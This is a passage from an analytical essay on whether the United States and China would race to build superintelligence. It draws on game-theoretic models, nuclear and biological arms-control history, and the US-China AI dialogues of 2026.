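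Tan's main remedy is to share the prize. In the example, states would wait as long as is best for both only if the loser received about 48% of it. A treaty could promise that share, but the loser would have to trust an overwhelmingly powerful winner to hand it over. Tan also considers making each state post collateral worth twice its losses from a global catastrophe, but concedes that nobody could afford this.

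### Why a state might race anyway

Even a state that would prefer a ban needs to know that its rival is keeping to it. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about this because arms control works best when a weapon is easy to distinguish from civilian technology and isn't integrated into the economy, and they expect a superintelligence project to meet both conditions. As of December 2026, that looks doubtful. The companies most likely to build superintelligence also sell coding assistants, and their research and commercial products need the same kinds of chips. Satellite images can reveal a data centre but not what is running on it. Inspectors who saw enough to be sure might also learn commercial and military secrets. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who think this trade-off is the main reason arms control is so rare.

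Verification is harder still if superintelligence would be decisive. If the advantage came suddenly, a state would have little time between catching a cheat and losing to it. Tan expects good monitoring to calm a race while both sides are far from the finish, but to set off a sprint once one side sees that the other is close. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Katzke and Futerman are right that verification doesn't have to be perfect, but they underestimate how good it would have to be.

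A rival may also be less afraid of a catastrophe. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, if the leader thinks a catastrophe would be five times as bad as a safe win is good, and the follower thinks it would be as bad as the win is good, the leader pauses and the follower races. The follower then wins 62% of the time. The leader still prefers this to both of them racing, so a follower can gain by pretending to be unafraid.

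Aschenbrenner and others argue that a state should therefore get well ahead and negotiate from there. Roussel and colleagues don't test this directly, but their formulas support it in some cases. The table shows how large the loss from a catastrophe must be, as a multiple of the gain from a safe win, before each state prefers to pause. Uncertainty is again 0.1, and the winner takes everything.

| Lead | Follower keeps to a joint pause above | Leader pauses even if the follower races above |
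|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

If both states think a catastrophe would be five times as bad as a safe win is good, a lead of 0.1 helps a great deal. Without a lead, they can get stuck in a race because neither trusts the other. With it, the leader pauses on its own and the follower joins it, so they need neither trust nor inspectors. But if both think a catastrophe would be only twice as bad as a safe win is good, a lead does harm. Level states could sustain a pause, but if one were 0.1 behind, it would break the pause and both would race. With a lead of 0.2, the leader would pause anyway and the follower would try to overtake it.

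Nuclear history offers modest evidence that rivals reach agreement more easily at parity than when one has a lead. The United States failed to get international control of atomic energy in 1946, when it had the only bombs. The first treaties limiting American and Soviet strategic arsenals came in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. But much else had changed by then, including the leaders of both countries, and the two had nearly gone to war over Cuba.

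### Races against rivals who were not racing

A state can also race against a rival that isn't racing. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard, who initiated the letter, feared what Hitler would do if only Germany had the bomb. The American bomb project cost about 0.4% of the country's GDP in its peak year. But Germany had decided against a crash programme in 1942, because a bomb would come too late to affect the war and the army needed the materials elsewhere.

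The project continued after its original purpose had disappeared. When it became clear in late 1944 that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, the physicist Joseph Rotblat asked to leave Los Alamos, where scientists were designing the American one. Very few others did. In August 1945, the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, which had no serious nuclear programme.

The missile gap of the late 1950s was a similar mistake. American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred long-range missiles by 1960 or 1961, but the gap turned out to be in America's favour. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst at the research organisation RAND, didn't join its generous pension plan because he doubted he would live to collect it. He later concluded that the fear had rested on an illusion. An earlier "bomber gap" was also illusory, and it had helped to justify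 an American fleet of more than 2,500 bombers.

False beliefs can destroy a ban as well as start a race. The United States gave up its biological weapons after 1969, and in 1972 both superpowers signed a treaty banning them. The treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union, assuming that the Americans would cheat, secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. This is probably the best historical argument for verification, since inspectors could have both detected the Soviet programme and reassured Soviet leaders that the Americans were complying.

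These cases show that a state should keep checking whether its rival is racing, and be prepared to stop if it isn't. They don't show that fear of a rival is usually mistaken. It was reasonable to worry about a German bomb in 1939, and governments also make the opposite error, as the CIA did when it predicted that the first Soviet bomb would come years later than it did.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, citing the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the idea has been constructed and promoted almost entirely by American actors. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which stand to gain from it. China could still be racing in secret, but if it isn't, an American sprint could persuade it to start.

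### What the two governments say

Since the spring of 2026 the American and Chinese governments have moved towards talking about AI risks, but they have not agreed to slow down. After Donald Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in May, China announced a dialogue on AI but gave no timetable. According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, the United States had not made a similar statement when the think tank published its analysis.

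In September the two leaders met again in Washington and agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would next meet by November. They also agreed to open a channel for discussing serious incidents, though it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Such a channel could prevent a war over a misunderstood cyberattack, but it doesn't give either side a way to check the other's progress in AI.

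At their next meeting, in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent: AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Neither side has explained how this will work, according to the headline of Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The agreement covers the use of AI in war and would not stop either country from building a superintelligence.

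Bessent insisted that the agreement had nothing to do with competition. He said American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. That same week, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. China can still buy Nvidia's H200 chip under licence, though Bessent said it had ordered few. Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race. So the American position is close to Aschenbrenner's idea of negotiating from a lead, but without his proposal to use part of that lead for safety.

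Chinese state media and commentators explained the American interest in talks differently. Before the September summit, Asia Times (2026) reported that they thought Washington feared China was gaining the advantage, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. They expected tighter American controls and argued that these would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. If China's leaders also believe this, they will see an American offer of restraint as an attempt to stop China from catching up, and a refusal as proof that the race is real. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
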